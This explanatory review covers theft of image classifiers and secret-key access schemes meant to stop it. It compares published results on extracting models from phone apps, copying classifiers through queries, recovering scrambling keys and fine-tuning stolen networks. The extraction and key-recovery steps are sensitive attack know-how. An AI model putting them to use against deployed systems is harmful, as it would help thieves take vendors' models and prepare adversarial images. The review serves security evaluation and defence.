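# Copying and unauthorised use of image classifiers, and how far secret-key access schemes prevent them

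## What is a deployed image classifier, and what does it mean to put a key on it?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes a picture and returns the class it belongs to, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". Companies sell classifiers as online services and install them in phones, cameras and customers' own servers. A good classifier is expensive to train but easy to copy. Someone can take the file that holds the network, or send the network enough pictures to train an imitation from its answers. Keyed access schemes make a classifier useful only to a person who applies a secret key. Most are designed to protect against theft of the file, and it is not obvious that they also hinder a person who can only send pictures and read the answers.

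### Inputs, outputs and weights

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). ResNet-50, a common classifier design, typically takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the last layer produces one score per class. A final step raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

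That list of numbers is the confidence vector. Some services return all or part of it. The documentation for Google Cloud's Vision service, for example, describes labels that each come with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other services return only the top-scoring class, called a hard label. A query is one image sent to the service and the answer it returns. Which kind of answer a service returns matters for copying, because a confidence vector gives more information per query than a hard label, including which class came second and how close its score was to the top one.

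The multipliers inside the layers are called weights. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 of them, stored in a 97.8-megabyte file, according to the *resnet50* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a popular free software library. PyTorch offers two such files, identical in structure and size. The network labels 76.1% of test images correctly with the older file and 80.9% with the newer one, which came from a better training recipe. The improvement comes entirely from the different weight values. PyTorch also publishes a compressed version that takes up 25.0 megabytes and still reaches 80.3%, so a thief has very little data to copy.

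Training is the process that finds these numbers. The network usually starts with random weights. A program shows it images whose classes people have already marked, and after each batch the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model theft by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), notes that developers must also gather samples, label them, often with the help of human experts, and choose settings such as the number of layers, which takes skill and many rounds of trial. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access*, by MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), reports that training on 1.2 million images takes days or weeks, even with graphics processors. Someone who copies the finished file gets the trained network without doing any of this work.

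### Behind a service or on a device

An owner who keeps the classifier on a server and charges per query can hide its structure and weights from customers, who see only inputs and outputs. The owner can also count queries, limit their rate and close accounts. Some customers cannot use a remote server. A camera may need an answer faster than a network connection allows, and a hospital may not want patient images to leave the building. The owner gives these customers the model file to run themselves.

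Once the owner ships the file, a customer or thief who can read the device's storage can copy the weights. Even if sealed hardware or signed software keeps the weights out of reach, the owner loses control over the number of queries. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026), a proposal for protecting classifiers on such devices, stresses that an attacker who holds the device can query it without limit or network delay.

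Security researchers sort attackers by what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and structure. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries and receive labels or confidences. Everything between is gray-box, a term that covers very different attackers. Under NIST's definition, it includes someone who has the weights but not the training data. Pei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the network's structure and the general defence but can only send queries. Two plainer names avoid this confusion. A weight holder has the classifier's file but not the key. A query-only attacker can send images and read answers but cannot see the weights.

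*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) distinguishes a customer who obtains a model lawfully and resells it against the licence from an attacker who rebuilds it through a paid query service. The choice of defence depends heavily on which of the two an owner faces. The reseller has an exact copy of the model, including any lock the owner built into it. The second attacker uses model extraction, which means training a new network to give the same answers as the original. The new network has its own weights and perhaps a different structure. It takes from the original only what the answers revealed, so a lock in the original's weights does not automatically carry over.

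### Marking a classifier and locking it

Much of the research on protecting classifiers is about proving ownership. A watermark is information that the owner hides in the network. The owner can put it in the weights, but must then inspect the suspect's file to find it. Alternatively, the owner can make the network give odd, prearranged answers to a set of secret test images, and then check for those answers with a few queries to the suspect's service. "Fingerprint" has two meanings in this literature. *CHIP (2025)*, which proposes a keyed scheme, uses it for traits that a network already has and that identify it without any change to its weights. Lederer and colleagues use it for a distinct mark in each customer's copy, which shows which customer leaked it.

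All of these help only after the theft, and only if the owner suspects one and can access the suspect's classifier. Lederer and colleagues call ownership verification a weak form of protection for this reason, and note that the burden of proof generally falls on the rights holder. The stolen classifier still works as well as before, since watermarks are designed not to affect accuracy. The owner may never suspect a thief who uses it privately, for example inside a factory.

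A keyed scheme aims to make a stolen classifier useless without the key. In *Turn Passive to Active*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this aim as actively controlling use rather than passively checking ownership, so that authorised users get normal performance and everyone else gets very poor performance or none. The key may act on the image before it enters the network, or on the network itself.

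Putting a key on a classifier differs from protecting it with a password or ordinary encryption. A password on an online service keeps strangers off the server but does not protect the model file once someone has copied it. Encryption makes the file unreadable, but a program has to decrypt the weights to run them, which leaves them in the machine's memory in usable form. A keyed classifier will typically run for anybody, but it runs badly without the key. Its protection therefore depends on the key staying secret, and Lederer and colleagues found that most proposals do not discuss how an owner would manage keys or withdraw a leaked one.

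### Three accuracies

The accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images, unseen in training, that it labels correctly. A keyed classifier has three accuracies: correct-key accuracy when the user applies the right key, wrong-key accuracy when the user applies some other key, and no-key accuracy when the user sends plain images and applies nothing. The first should lie close to the accuracy of the same network without protection. The other two should lie close to chance, the accuracy of a blind guess. For C equally common classes chance is 1/C, which is 10% for 10 classes, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. (Where one class is much more common than the rest, always naming that class does better than 1/C.)

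Most of the results come from three public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes of only 600 images each. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger images in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation.

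MaungMaung and Kiya measured all three accuracies on all three collections. In one version of their scheme, a program inverts some of the colour values in each block of 4 by 4 pixels before the network receives the image, and the key determines which ones. Each figure in the wrong-key column is an average over 1,000 random keys.

| Collection | Chance | Unprotected network | Correct key | Wrong key | No key |
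|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.45% | 93.41% | 12.67% | 12.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 77.67% | 73.11% | 1.32% | 1.62% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 73.70% | 72.63% | 0.68% | 0.36% |

Here the lock lowers the rightful user's accuracy by between one and five percentage points and leaves everyone else near chance. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, however, the same scheme on CIFAR-10 gave 92.68% accuracy with the correct key, 88.27% with a wrong one and 89.00% with none, so it barely hindered unauthorised users. Accuracy with a wrong key can also differ widely from accuracy with no key. In *SpanKey*, Yan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a key that acts on its inner layers, and one version reached 90.4% with the correct key, 90.1% with a wrong key and 81.8% with no key. Testing only the no-key case would not have revealed that practically any key opened that classifier.

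One scheme in the survey by Lederer and colleagues had the goal of lowering accuracy by 20 percentage points for anyone without the key. A thief who copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right 93% of the time would then have one that is right 73% of the time, which is more than seven times chance and possibly good enough for some uses. Comparing accuracy without the key to chance is a stricter and more informative test than measuring the loss.

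### Fine-tuning and the from-scratch baseline

Wrong-key accuracy is measured before the thief changes the stolen classifier. Even if it is at chance, a thief who has the weights can keep training the network. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing network on new data, usually with smaller weight updates than in the original training. It is common because a network that can already detect edges, textures and shapes needs far fewer examples to learn a new task. The trainer may freeze most layers and replace only the last one, or update all the weights. In a fine-tuning attack, the thief trains the locked classifier on a small set of labelled images until it works without the owner's key.

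The accuracy an attacker reaches by fine-tuning a stolen network means little unless it is compared with the from-scratch baseline, which is the accuracy the attacker could get from the same labelled images without the stolen weights. Yan reports both for a keyed classifier of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. With 50 labelled images, the fine-tuned stolen network reached 97.9%, close to the 99.0% that a user with the right key gets. A new network trained on the same images reached 64.8%, so the stolen weights added 33 points. With 5,000 images, the stolen network reached 99.1% and the new one 96.9%, so an attacker with that much data would gain little from the theft.

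Comparing an attack with the baseline can also show that a scheme that looks broken is not. Yan tried a second attack, which kept only the first stage of the stolen network and trained a new final layer on top of it. With 5,000 images this gave 95.8% accuracy, but starting afresh gave 96.9%, so the attacker did better without that part of the stolen file.

An attacker's accuracy doesn't show whether the key worked unless it is compared with that of a new network trained on the same images. MaungMaung and Kiya fine-tuned their protected CIFAR-10 network with a key chosen by the attacker. The version in the table above reached 47.41% with 1,000 images and 87.06% with 10,000. They count the scheme as robust because both figures fall short of the 93.41% that the correct key gives. But 10,000 images are a fifth of the training set, and the paper doesn't report how accurate a new network trained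 on them would be. If it would also have reached 87%, the stolen weights contributed nothing and the key worked. If it would have reached 70%, the stolen weights gave the attacker 17 percentage points.

In a different comparison, the attacker steals a CIFAR-100 classifier and adapts it to CIFAR-10. An unprotected network reached 90.60% accuracy and the protected one 83.52%. The key therefore reduced the attacker's accuracy by about 7 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the 83.52% came from using the stolen classifier.

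A baseline trained from random weights can be too weak. In practice, an attacker with little data would fine-tune a model that anyone can download, such as a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. The comparison should include this option because it doesn't require stolen weights. The public weights may provide much of what a thief hoped to gain from a classifier of everyday objects, but probably much less of what they hoped to gain from one that reads X-rays.

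## Who takes or misuses classifiers, and which attackers do keyed schemes assume?

The easiest classifiers to steal are probably the ones inside phone apps. An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can download and unpack. If the app recognises faces or reads bank cards without a network connection, its classifier has to be in that archive or be downloaded soon after installation, so a thief doesn't need access to the owner's computers.

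### Models inside phone apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how common this exposure was. They collected 46,753 trending, new or recently updated Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Their program searched each app for known machine-learning libraries and model files. It then used a file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look, to check whether the file was encrypted. Encrypted files score close to the maximum of 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, stored their models without any encryption.

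The other 866 apps encrypted their models. The researchers wrote a second program that ran an app on their own phone, watched its memory and copied the decrypted model when it appeared. They chose 82 apps but could start the machine-learning feature in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps first required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted the model from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. Because app makers often license the same model, those 18 extractions exposed 347 apps. In 12 of the 15 cases that the paper lists in detail, the program took the model from memory that the app was about to release without wiping it.

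The researchers deliberately kept the attack simple, so a skilled thief would probably have done better on those 29 apps. The team favoured widely used models and could not get far enough with most of its chosen apps to try the attack, so the 62% is not an estimate for all encrypted apps.

Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One loan app used one model to read identity cards and another for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph. The app's makers had encrypted each model, packed them together and encrypted the package, but Sun and colleagues' program still found the unencrypted models in memory. The researchers told 12 vendors that their models had leaked. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

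These counts are from 2020, and extraction tools have improved since. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering networks from compiled programs, describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically extracts models from apps and reuses the app functions that go with them. It got 82.73% of the models to run. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) lists several other defences that app makers have, including converting the model into program code that is harder to parse, masking the weights until the app runs, and asking a remote server for permission before each user can start. All of them leave a working model somewhere on the phone while it is in use.

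Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on phone models in *SoK* and judged the existing defences to be partial. They also found that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how the app is deployed, so a given app may not be vulnerable to all of them.

### Operating systems, insiders and side channels

Models built into an operating system are exposed in much the same way. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse using NeuralHash, a network that gives near-identical pictures the same short code. Later that month a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found a version of the network in software Apple had already released, and published instructions for extracting it and converting it to a standard format. Within about a day, other people had produced pairs of different pictures with the same code. Apple said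 that this was not the final version. NeuralHash is not a classifier, but the case clearly shows that people can extract an image network from a device and quickly use the copy to prepare misleading images.

An insider who already has a classifier's weights doesn't need to reverse-engineer it. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) worry that a firm that trains classifiers for customers, and so holds their data and the finished weights, could sell the weights to a competitor. This scenario is plausible but has not been measured. The best-known leak of this general kind involved a language model, Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared online in 2023 after the company released them to approved researchers. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews keyed schemes, uses that leak as its motivating example.

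A thief who cannot read the file or the memory may still be able to use a side channel, which is a trace that a computation leaves, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access. The representative thefts of phone models cited by Huang and colleagues include two side-channel attacks, four attacks that analyse an app's files and four that watch the app run. Side channels matter most to owners who have already blocked the easier attacks.

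### What a thief gains

The most obvious gain from stealing a model is free use. Sun and colleagues report that a company licensing face recognition from the Chinese supplier Face++ for unlimited offline use paid between $50,000 and $200,000 a year. They estimate that a comparable model would cost $772,040 to develop: $725,000 for a year's salary for five engineers, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $9,000 for labelling 750,000 images at the cheapest rate. The total depends almost entirely on the size of the team and how long it works. A thief who has avoided these costs can undercut the owner's price. The thief may also need to do little further work. More than 81% of the apps contained models that an attacker could use directly, since they took ordinary images or video and ran on common software.

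An attacker can also use a stolen classifier to develop adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the scores, and can test thousands of versions, unseen by the owner, before sending one to the real system. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 apps, 59% of the machine-learning apps they identified, and one liveness model was in 81 different apps. An image that fools a stolen copy of that model might fool all 81. They infer this risk from the models that the apps contained and did not attack the identity checks.

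The attacker can also change the model and put it back in the app. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. An attacker extracts its classifier, trains it to misread any sign that carries a certain mark, and rebuilds the app with the altered version.

Finally, a classifier can reveal something about the images used to train it. In a model inversion attack, the attacker searches for a picture that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. Pei and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognises celebrities' faces. They took an image generator trained on public photographs and repeatedly adjusted its input so that the generated face scored higher for the target person. For 50 people, a separate recognition program matched the reconstructed face to the right person 82.71% of the time. The attacker in this test did not have the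 classifier's weights and estimated from its answers which adjustments would raise the score. An attacker with the weights could calculate these adjustments directly. Faces are close to a worst case because each class is one person, whereas a reconstruction of the class "truck" would reveal much less.

### Five attackers

Attackers obtain different things from these thefts, and a key may stop one kind of theft but not another. Five kinds cover most of the relevant cases.

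- A weight holder without data has no suitable labelled images. This attacker can run the network as it is, try keys, or study the program around it, but has no reliable way to measure whether a guessed key has worked.
- A weight holder with data also has some labelled images, perhaps a few hundred that they labelled themselves. They can score guesses at the key and carry out a fine-tuning attack.
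- A query-only attacker without the key sends ordinary images to a locked classifier and sees the answers it gives to unauthorised users.
- A disloyal user has a valid key and abuses it, by passing it on, by copying the unlocked classifier, or by using its correct answers to train another one.
- A service caller is an outsider who queries a service that applies the key on every caller's behalf. This person has no key and does not need one, because the answers are as good as a rightful user's.

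Some evidence suggests that disloyal users are common. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of several apps using the same model licence, including one licence in 12 apps. Some of the companies may have shared their licences, but others may have had them stolen, since developers usually shipped the licence unprotected inside the app. Keys for classifiers could spread in the same way. According to the forum post, an owner who trains a network on scrambled images has to retrain it to change the key. The owner would therefore have to train a separate network for each customer to give them different keys. If all customers shared one key, the owner could not tell who had leaked it.

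A service caller and a query-only attacker send the same images and differ only in where the owner applies the key. A public website that labels holiday photographs has to apply the key on the server, because its customers send ordinary pictures. The key then protects the website if someone steals the classifier file from the server, but it doesn't make the answers less useful to someone collecting them to train a copy.

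### What five schemes assume

The table compares the assumptions stated in five papers, each with a different scheme. MaungMaung and Kiya scramble every image in small blocks. Gao and colleagues use an image generator to redraw each image according to a secret text prompt, such as an instruction to use an oil pastel style. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to each image a secret pattern derived from the physical quirks of an authorised chip. Yan alters the signals inside the network using random mixtures of a few secret vectors, called the basis. Pei and colleagues add disruptive noise inside the network unless the image carries a hidden credential.

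| Paper | What the attacker holds | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Attackers outside the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaungMaung and Kiya | The stolen model and a small part of the training data | The type of scrambling and the block size | To find the key, replace it with a new one, or adapt the model to another task | Query-only attacker, disloyal user, service caller |
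| Gao and colleagues | The leaked model and, in one test, ten redrawn training images | The image generator and its settings, but not the prompt | To use the model for its original task | Disloyal user, service caller |
| Yang and colleagues | The complete model file and labelled images, but not the authorised chip | That a lock exists, but not the pattern, its size or its position | To find a pattern that restores accuracy, or to retrain the model | Query-only attacker, disloyal user, service caller |
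| Yan | The weights, a little labelled data and a limited number of queries | Neither the basis nor where and how strongly it acts | To get a usable classifier | Disloyal user (except in a test with a leaked basis), service caller |
| Pei and colleagues | Unlimited queries and the confidences that come back | The network's structure and the general defence | To copy the model or recover training images | Both weight holders (though the paper tests one), disloyal user, service caller |

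None of the papers includes the service caller in its stated assumptions, and almost none considers the disloyal user, although Yan does test what happens when the basis leaks and finds that any random key made from it then unlocks the classifier. A claim in these papers that a scheme is robust therefore does not show whether it resists an attacker who receives correct answers.

Four of the papers start with an attacker who has stolen the model file. Only Pei and colleagues start with one who can do no more than query the model. They assume that signed software or something similar keeps the attacker away from the weights and the device's memory. Later in the paper, they test fine-tuning by an attacker who has the weights and a tenth of the training data. They also concede that someone able to edit the model's parameters could in theory find the protection and bypass it. Anyone who has copied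 the file to their own computer can edit it, so the scheme's main claim depends on the device's other defences.

Gao and colleagues mention theft by query as well as leaked files. They argue that a locked model naturally resists query theft, because an attacker who sends ordinary images can only copy a network that gives wrong answers. This is reasonable for a query-only attacker, but it does not extend to a service caller, who sees the right answers. The paper's main experiments test guesses at the prompt and do not include a copying attack.

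The schemes also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. MaungMaung and Kiya follow this closely, since their attacker knows the method and the block size. Yan also keeps secret which layers the key acts on and how strongly, but an attacker might work this out from the program that runs the network. In the more secure version of their scheme, Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which extra set of weights the owner has loaded into the image generator. They suggest downloading these weights from a public website, but an attacker could download the same files and try each one, so the number of files limits how much protection this part of the secret gives.

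Papers differ on what counts as "a small amount of data" for an attacker. Yang and colleagues give their fine-tuning attacker 100 images, Yan gives between 50 and 5,000, and MaungMaung and Kiya give between 100 and 10,000. Pei and colleagues test with a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, which is 5,000. A scheme that holds against 100 images may fail against 5,000, so the accuracies these papers report after fine-tuning are comparable only when the number of images is the same.

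### Does a key help when it sits on the same device?

A reader of *Preventing AI Misuse* raised a more basic objection in the comments. To run a classifier, an untrusted device needs usable weights in its memory. The key must be there too, even in a scheme that scrambles images, because the device must scramble each new picture before classifying it. The device's owner can read both, so the commenter asked what these schemes add to ordinary encryption of the model file when it is not in use.

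The phone study supports the objection. One malware detector's developers left its model unencrypted and hid the input format instead, assuming that nobody could use the model without it. Scrambling images with a key relies on a similar idea. Sun and colleagues hooked into the app's decryption code while it ran, recovered the input format and could then use the model.

An attacker can work out some image keys by comparing an image before and after scrambling, without finding the key in memory. The colour-inverting version of the scheme by MaungMaung and Kiya replaces each selected value *v* with 255 − *v*, which always changes the value because 255 is odd. The same pattern of choices applies to every block, so an attacker who sees one block of 4 by 4 pixels before and after scrambling can read off all 48 bits of the key, one for each of the three colours in the 16 pixels. An attacker without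 such a pair would face 2^48 possible keys, or about 280 trillion.

Storing the key in protected hardware, such as a chip that uses a key without ever releasing it, is not enough to protect the colour-inverting scheme, because the device's owner can compare the image that enters the chip with the image that leaves it. The chip-based scheme of Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness. It adds a pattern to each image using a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so a thief who has only the model file cannot generate the right pattern. But in their experiments the pattern is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the classifier cannot check where a patch came from. A disloyal user who reads one patched image out of memory could paste the same patch onto pictures on any other computer.

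Protected hardware protects a classifier better when it also performs part of the classification. The forum post describes a scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues in which each key bit decides whether the processor flips the sign of a neuron's weighted sum. The arithmetic circuit itself does the flip, so neither the key nor a normal set of weights has to appear in ordinary memory. The scheme requires a customised processor. The commenter preferred to run the whole classifier in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read, but would not trust an enclave to withstand an attack by a state.

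The post's author also replied that some keyed schemes never restore plain weights. The author accepted that Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight and decrypts them for use, amounts to encrypting the file. A related scheme, AdvParams, spoils only a few dozen important weights, which makes unlocking faster but still leaves a normal classifier in memory afterwards. By contrast, a network trained on scrambled images has the same weights in storage and in use, and they work properly only with scrambled input, so a thief who copies them from memory still has a locked classifier.

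That difference is useful when the key and the weights can be on separate machines. Suppose a hospital scrambles its images on its own computers and sends them to a rented server that runs the classifier. The server's operator can copy the weights but never handles the key. Ordinary file encryption could not keep the key from the operator, because the server would have to decrypt the file to run the classifier. As a weight holder, the operator could still try to fine-tune the classifier with any labelled images they had.

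The training firm that worries Gao and colleagues is a similar case. If an owner redrew the images and sent the firm only the results, the firm could train the classifier without learning the prompt. But it would hold the entire redrawn collection, whereas the attacker in the paper's leak test saw ten redrawn images. Gao and colleagues claim robustness only where the data has not fully leaked or the owner has loaded extra weights into the generator. Their experiments do not show how well the lock would hold against the firm that trained the classifier.

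The commenter is largely right when the thief owns the phone. A key that acts on the image gives the thief a second thing to copy, and someone who can already extract a decrypted model from memory has most of the skills needed to extract the key. The post's author conceded that a state or a large company could probably bypass these schemes, but defended them as an extra layer of protection that would stop less capable thieves.

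## How is a classifier copied through queries alone, and what does it cost?

An attacker can copy the simplest classifiers from their answers alone, using only school algebra. A logistic regression, which decides between two classes, multiplies each of its *d* input numbers by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It converts the total, *z*, into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attacker who receives a confidence *p* can recover *z*, because *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and the bias, and *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

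An attacker can copy a logistic regression with two inputs in three queries. Suppose thequer­ies (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return confidences of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Reversing the sigmoid function, the classifier's last step, gives totals of about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first total is the bias, since both inputs were zero. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. A logistic regression that reads greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, so copying it would take 785 queries, one for each weight and one for the bias.

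In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that copying a classifier through queries worked on commercial services. They trained classifiers in their own accounts at Amazon and then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying a logistic regression for handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores at the time.

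Returning only hard labels slows the attack but does not prevent it. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, which locates a point on the boundary between the classes after about 20 queries. At that point *z* is zero, so the attacker again has a linear equation, but it takes about 20 queries to get instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues' hard-label attacks matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

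### Training a copy from the answers

Most attackers copy a deep network by training one of their own, because a deep network does not reduce to one set of linear equations that they could solve. They gather images, send them to the target, and train the copy on those images, using the target's outputs as labels in place of human ones.

The target classifier may return its confidence in each class or only the most likely class, called a hard label. Suppose it gives an image 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck, while the partly trained copy gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the attacker sees all three confidences, training moves the copy's numbers towards them. If the attacker sees only the label "cat", training moves the copy towards 1.00 for cat and 0 for the other classes, and the attacker doesn't learn that the target gave dog 0.25.

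After a first round of training, the attacker can use the copy to choose which images to send next. This is called active learning, and it saves queries by skipping images that the copy already labels with near certainty, since training on them would improve it little. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) filters a public image collection in three steps. It picks the images about which the copy is least certain, keeps a varied subset of those, and then selects the ones on which it predicts the copy and the target will differ most. It sends these to the target, receives hard labels, trains the copy further and repeats the process.

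Marich used about 1,000 to 8,500 queries and produced copies with roughly 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy. If the target is right 90% of the time, for example, the copy would be right between 54% and 86% of the time. These figures cover both image and text classifiers. In one test, the attackers copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using ImageNet pictures, most of which show things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. The copy also had a different structure from the target.

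Attackers with very few images can make more by altering the ones they have. In a method introduced by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker changes each image slightly in the direction that lowers the copy's confidence in its class, then gets the target's label for the result. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) uses this method with ten starting images for each of ten classes. Each round doubles the collection by adding one altered version of every image, so ten rounds turn the original 100 images into 102,400 queries. The targets include networks that turn an image into random pulses, so the same image can get different labels. To average out this randomness, one version of the attack sends every image five times and keeps the most common label, which limits it to 20,480 different images for the same number of queries.

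### Which factors matter most

Published attacks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one works better than another. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, varied these factors systematically. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran 180 versions of the attack against each, always with hard labels. The attacks used 1,000 to 45,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

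The choice of images had a large effect. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy, trained from public ImageNet weights, of a ResNet-34 target that was 93.61% accurate. CINIC-10 is a public collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but harder images. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

| Images sent to the target | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
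|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the target's own training collection | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| Generated images | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |

An attacker who sent 10,000 generated images still got a less accurate copy than one who used the smallest budget, 1,000 queries, with images from the original collection. Testing on generated images would also have led an attacker without real pictures to think the copy was far better than it was. The copy made with 1,000 generated images was right on 94.58% of other generated images, but on only 66.06% of real CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker using CINIC-10 would instead have underestimated the copy, since the 45,000-query version scored 71.02% on the attacker's own test images and 89.43% on CIFAR-10.

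Images from an unrelated field produce even worse copies. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an experiment in which the target classified microscope images of tissue, and the attacker sent it mostly everyday photographs and a different kind of tissue image. The copies were right only about 36% to 40% of the time.

The copy's starting weights mattered about as much as the images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a small network called SimpleNet that started from random weights reached 50.41%, more than 30 points below the ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. By 45,000 queries, the gap had shrunk to about five points. The two networks also differ in design, so the starting weights may not account for the whole gap.

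Many earlier papers advised attackers to choose a network at least as complex as the target. *Attackers Can Do Better* instead recommends matching the network's complexity to the available data. With 1,000 images, the ResNet-18 was a better copy of the ResNet-34 than another ResNet-34 was (82.31% against 79.35%). With 45,000 images, the larger network was better (96.67% against 95.29%).

Active learning did not always improve the copies. With 10,000 generated images, it raised the accuracy of the copy in the table from 73.72% to 78.51%. With 1,000 or 5,000 images, it sometimes made the copies worse, probably because a copy trained on so few images cannot yet be used to identify informative ones.

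In earlier work, every reviewed paper that compared confidences with hard labels found that confidences produced better copies. One attack by Atli and colleagues used 100,000 unrelated public images and produced a copy with 88.20% accuracy when the target returned confidences, but 53.60% when it returned only labels. The gap looks smaller when the attacker has good images. Jagielski and colleagues reached 93.29% using confidences and 4,000 queries from the original collection, while *Attackers Can Do Better* reports 90.22% using labels and 5,000 queries. The targets and training methods differed, so not all of that three-point gap is due to the labels. Hiding confidences therefore hinders attackers with poor images most, while those with thousands of relevant images can largely do without confidences.

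### A copy can be more accurate than the target

Accuracy and fidelity (how often a copy agrees with its target) are easy to confuse because they usually rise together, but they differed in one result in *Attackers Can Do Better*. The target was the ResNet-34 with 93.61% accuracy. The attacker started with another ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights and trained it on the target's labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The copy was right 96.67% of the time, three points more than the target, but agreed with the target on only 93.50% of the test images.

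The target misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. The copy classified 452 of these correctly and repeated the target's mistake on 135. It agreed with the target on 98.44% of the images that the target classified correctly. This is because another network can learn the pattern behind a classifier's correct answers from the images, while the mistakes depend much more on chance events in the classifier's own training.

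For this reason, the target's accuracy roughly limits the copy's fidelity. Copies made with 45,000 queries and the same structure as their targets reached fidelities of 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84%, each just below the accuracy of its target. The limit isn't exact, since a ResNet-34 copy of a SimpleNet with 91.76% accuracy agreed with it on 91.95% of images. Still, a more accurate classifier is generally easier to imitate.

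The more accurate copy also shows why a from-scratch baseline is useful. Its accuracy came partly from the free ImageNet weights and partly from 45,000 images the attacker already had. Another target had the same structure and also started from ImageNet weights, but it was trained on CIFAR-10's true labels and reached 97.14%. The attacker took only a set of slightly faulty labels from the 93.61% classifier, so someone with the true labels would have done better without the attack.

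The attacker's purpose determines whether accuracy or fidelity matters. A competitor who wants to sell a cheaper service needs accuracy and has no need to reproduce the target's mistakes. Someone preparing adversarial images needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target, and high fidelity on ordinary pictures may not ensure this. The researchers made minimally altered images that fooled their copies, and between 0% and 16% of these also fooled the targets. They suspect that the alterations were too small and that stronger ones would have fooled the targets more often.

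### Why earlier comparisons were unfair

The largest review of how researchers test these attacks is *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team. It covers 47 papers on copying image classifiers, sorted by the attacker's images (original, related, unrelated or generated), the target's output (labels, confidences or explanations) and whether the copy has the same structure as the target. The team argues that attacks are comparable only if they fall in the same one of the 24 resulting combinations. The most popular combination contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none.

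Papers have nevertheless drawn conclusions by comparing attacks run under different conditions. Correia-Silva and colleagues compared related with unrelated images and concluded that random pictures are enough for an effective attack. Their CIFAR-10 copy reached 94.00% with 3.4 million queries using unrelated images, and 90.00% with 269,000 queries using related ones. *Attackers Can Do Better* points out this difference in queries, and reports 89.71% with 45,000 related images and only hard labels, whereas Correia-Silva's team had access to confidences.

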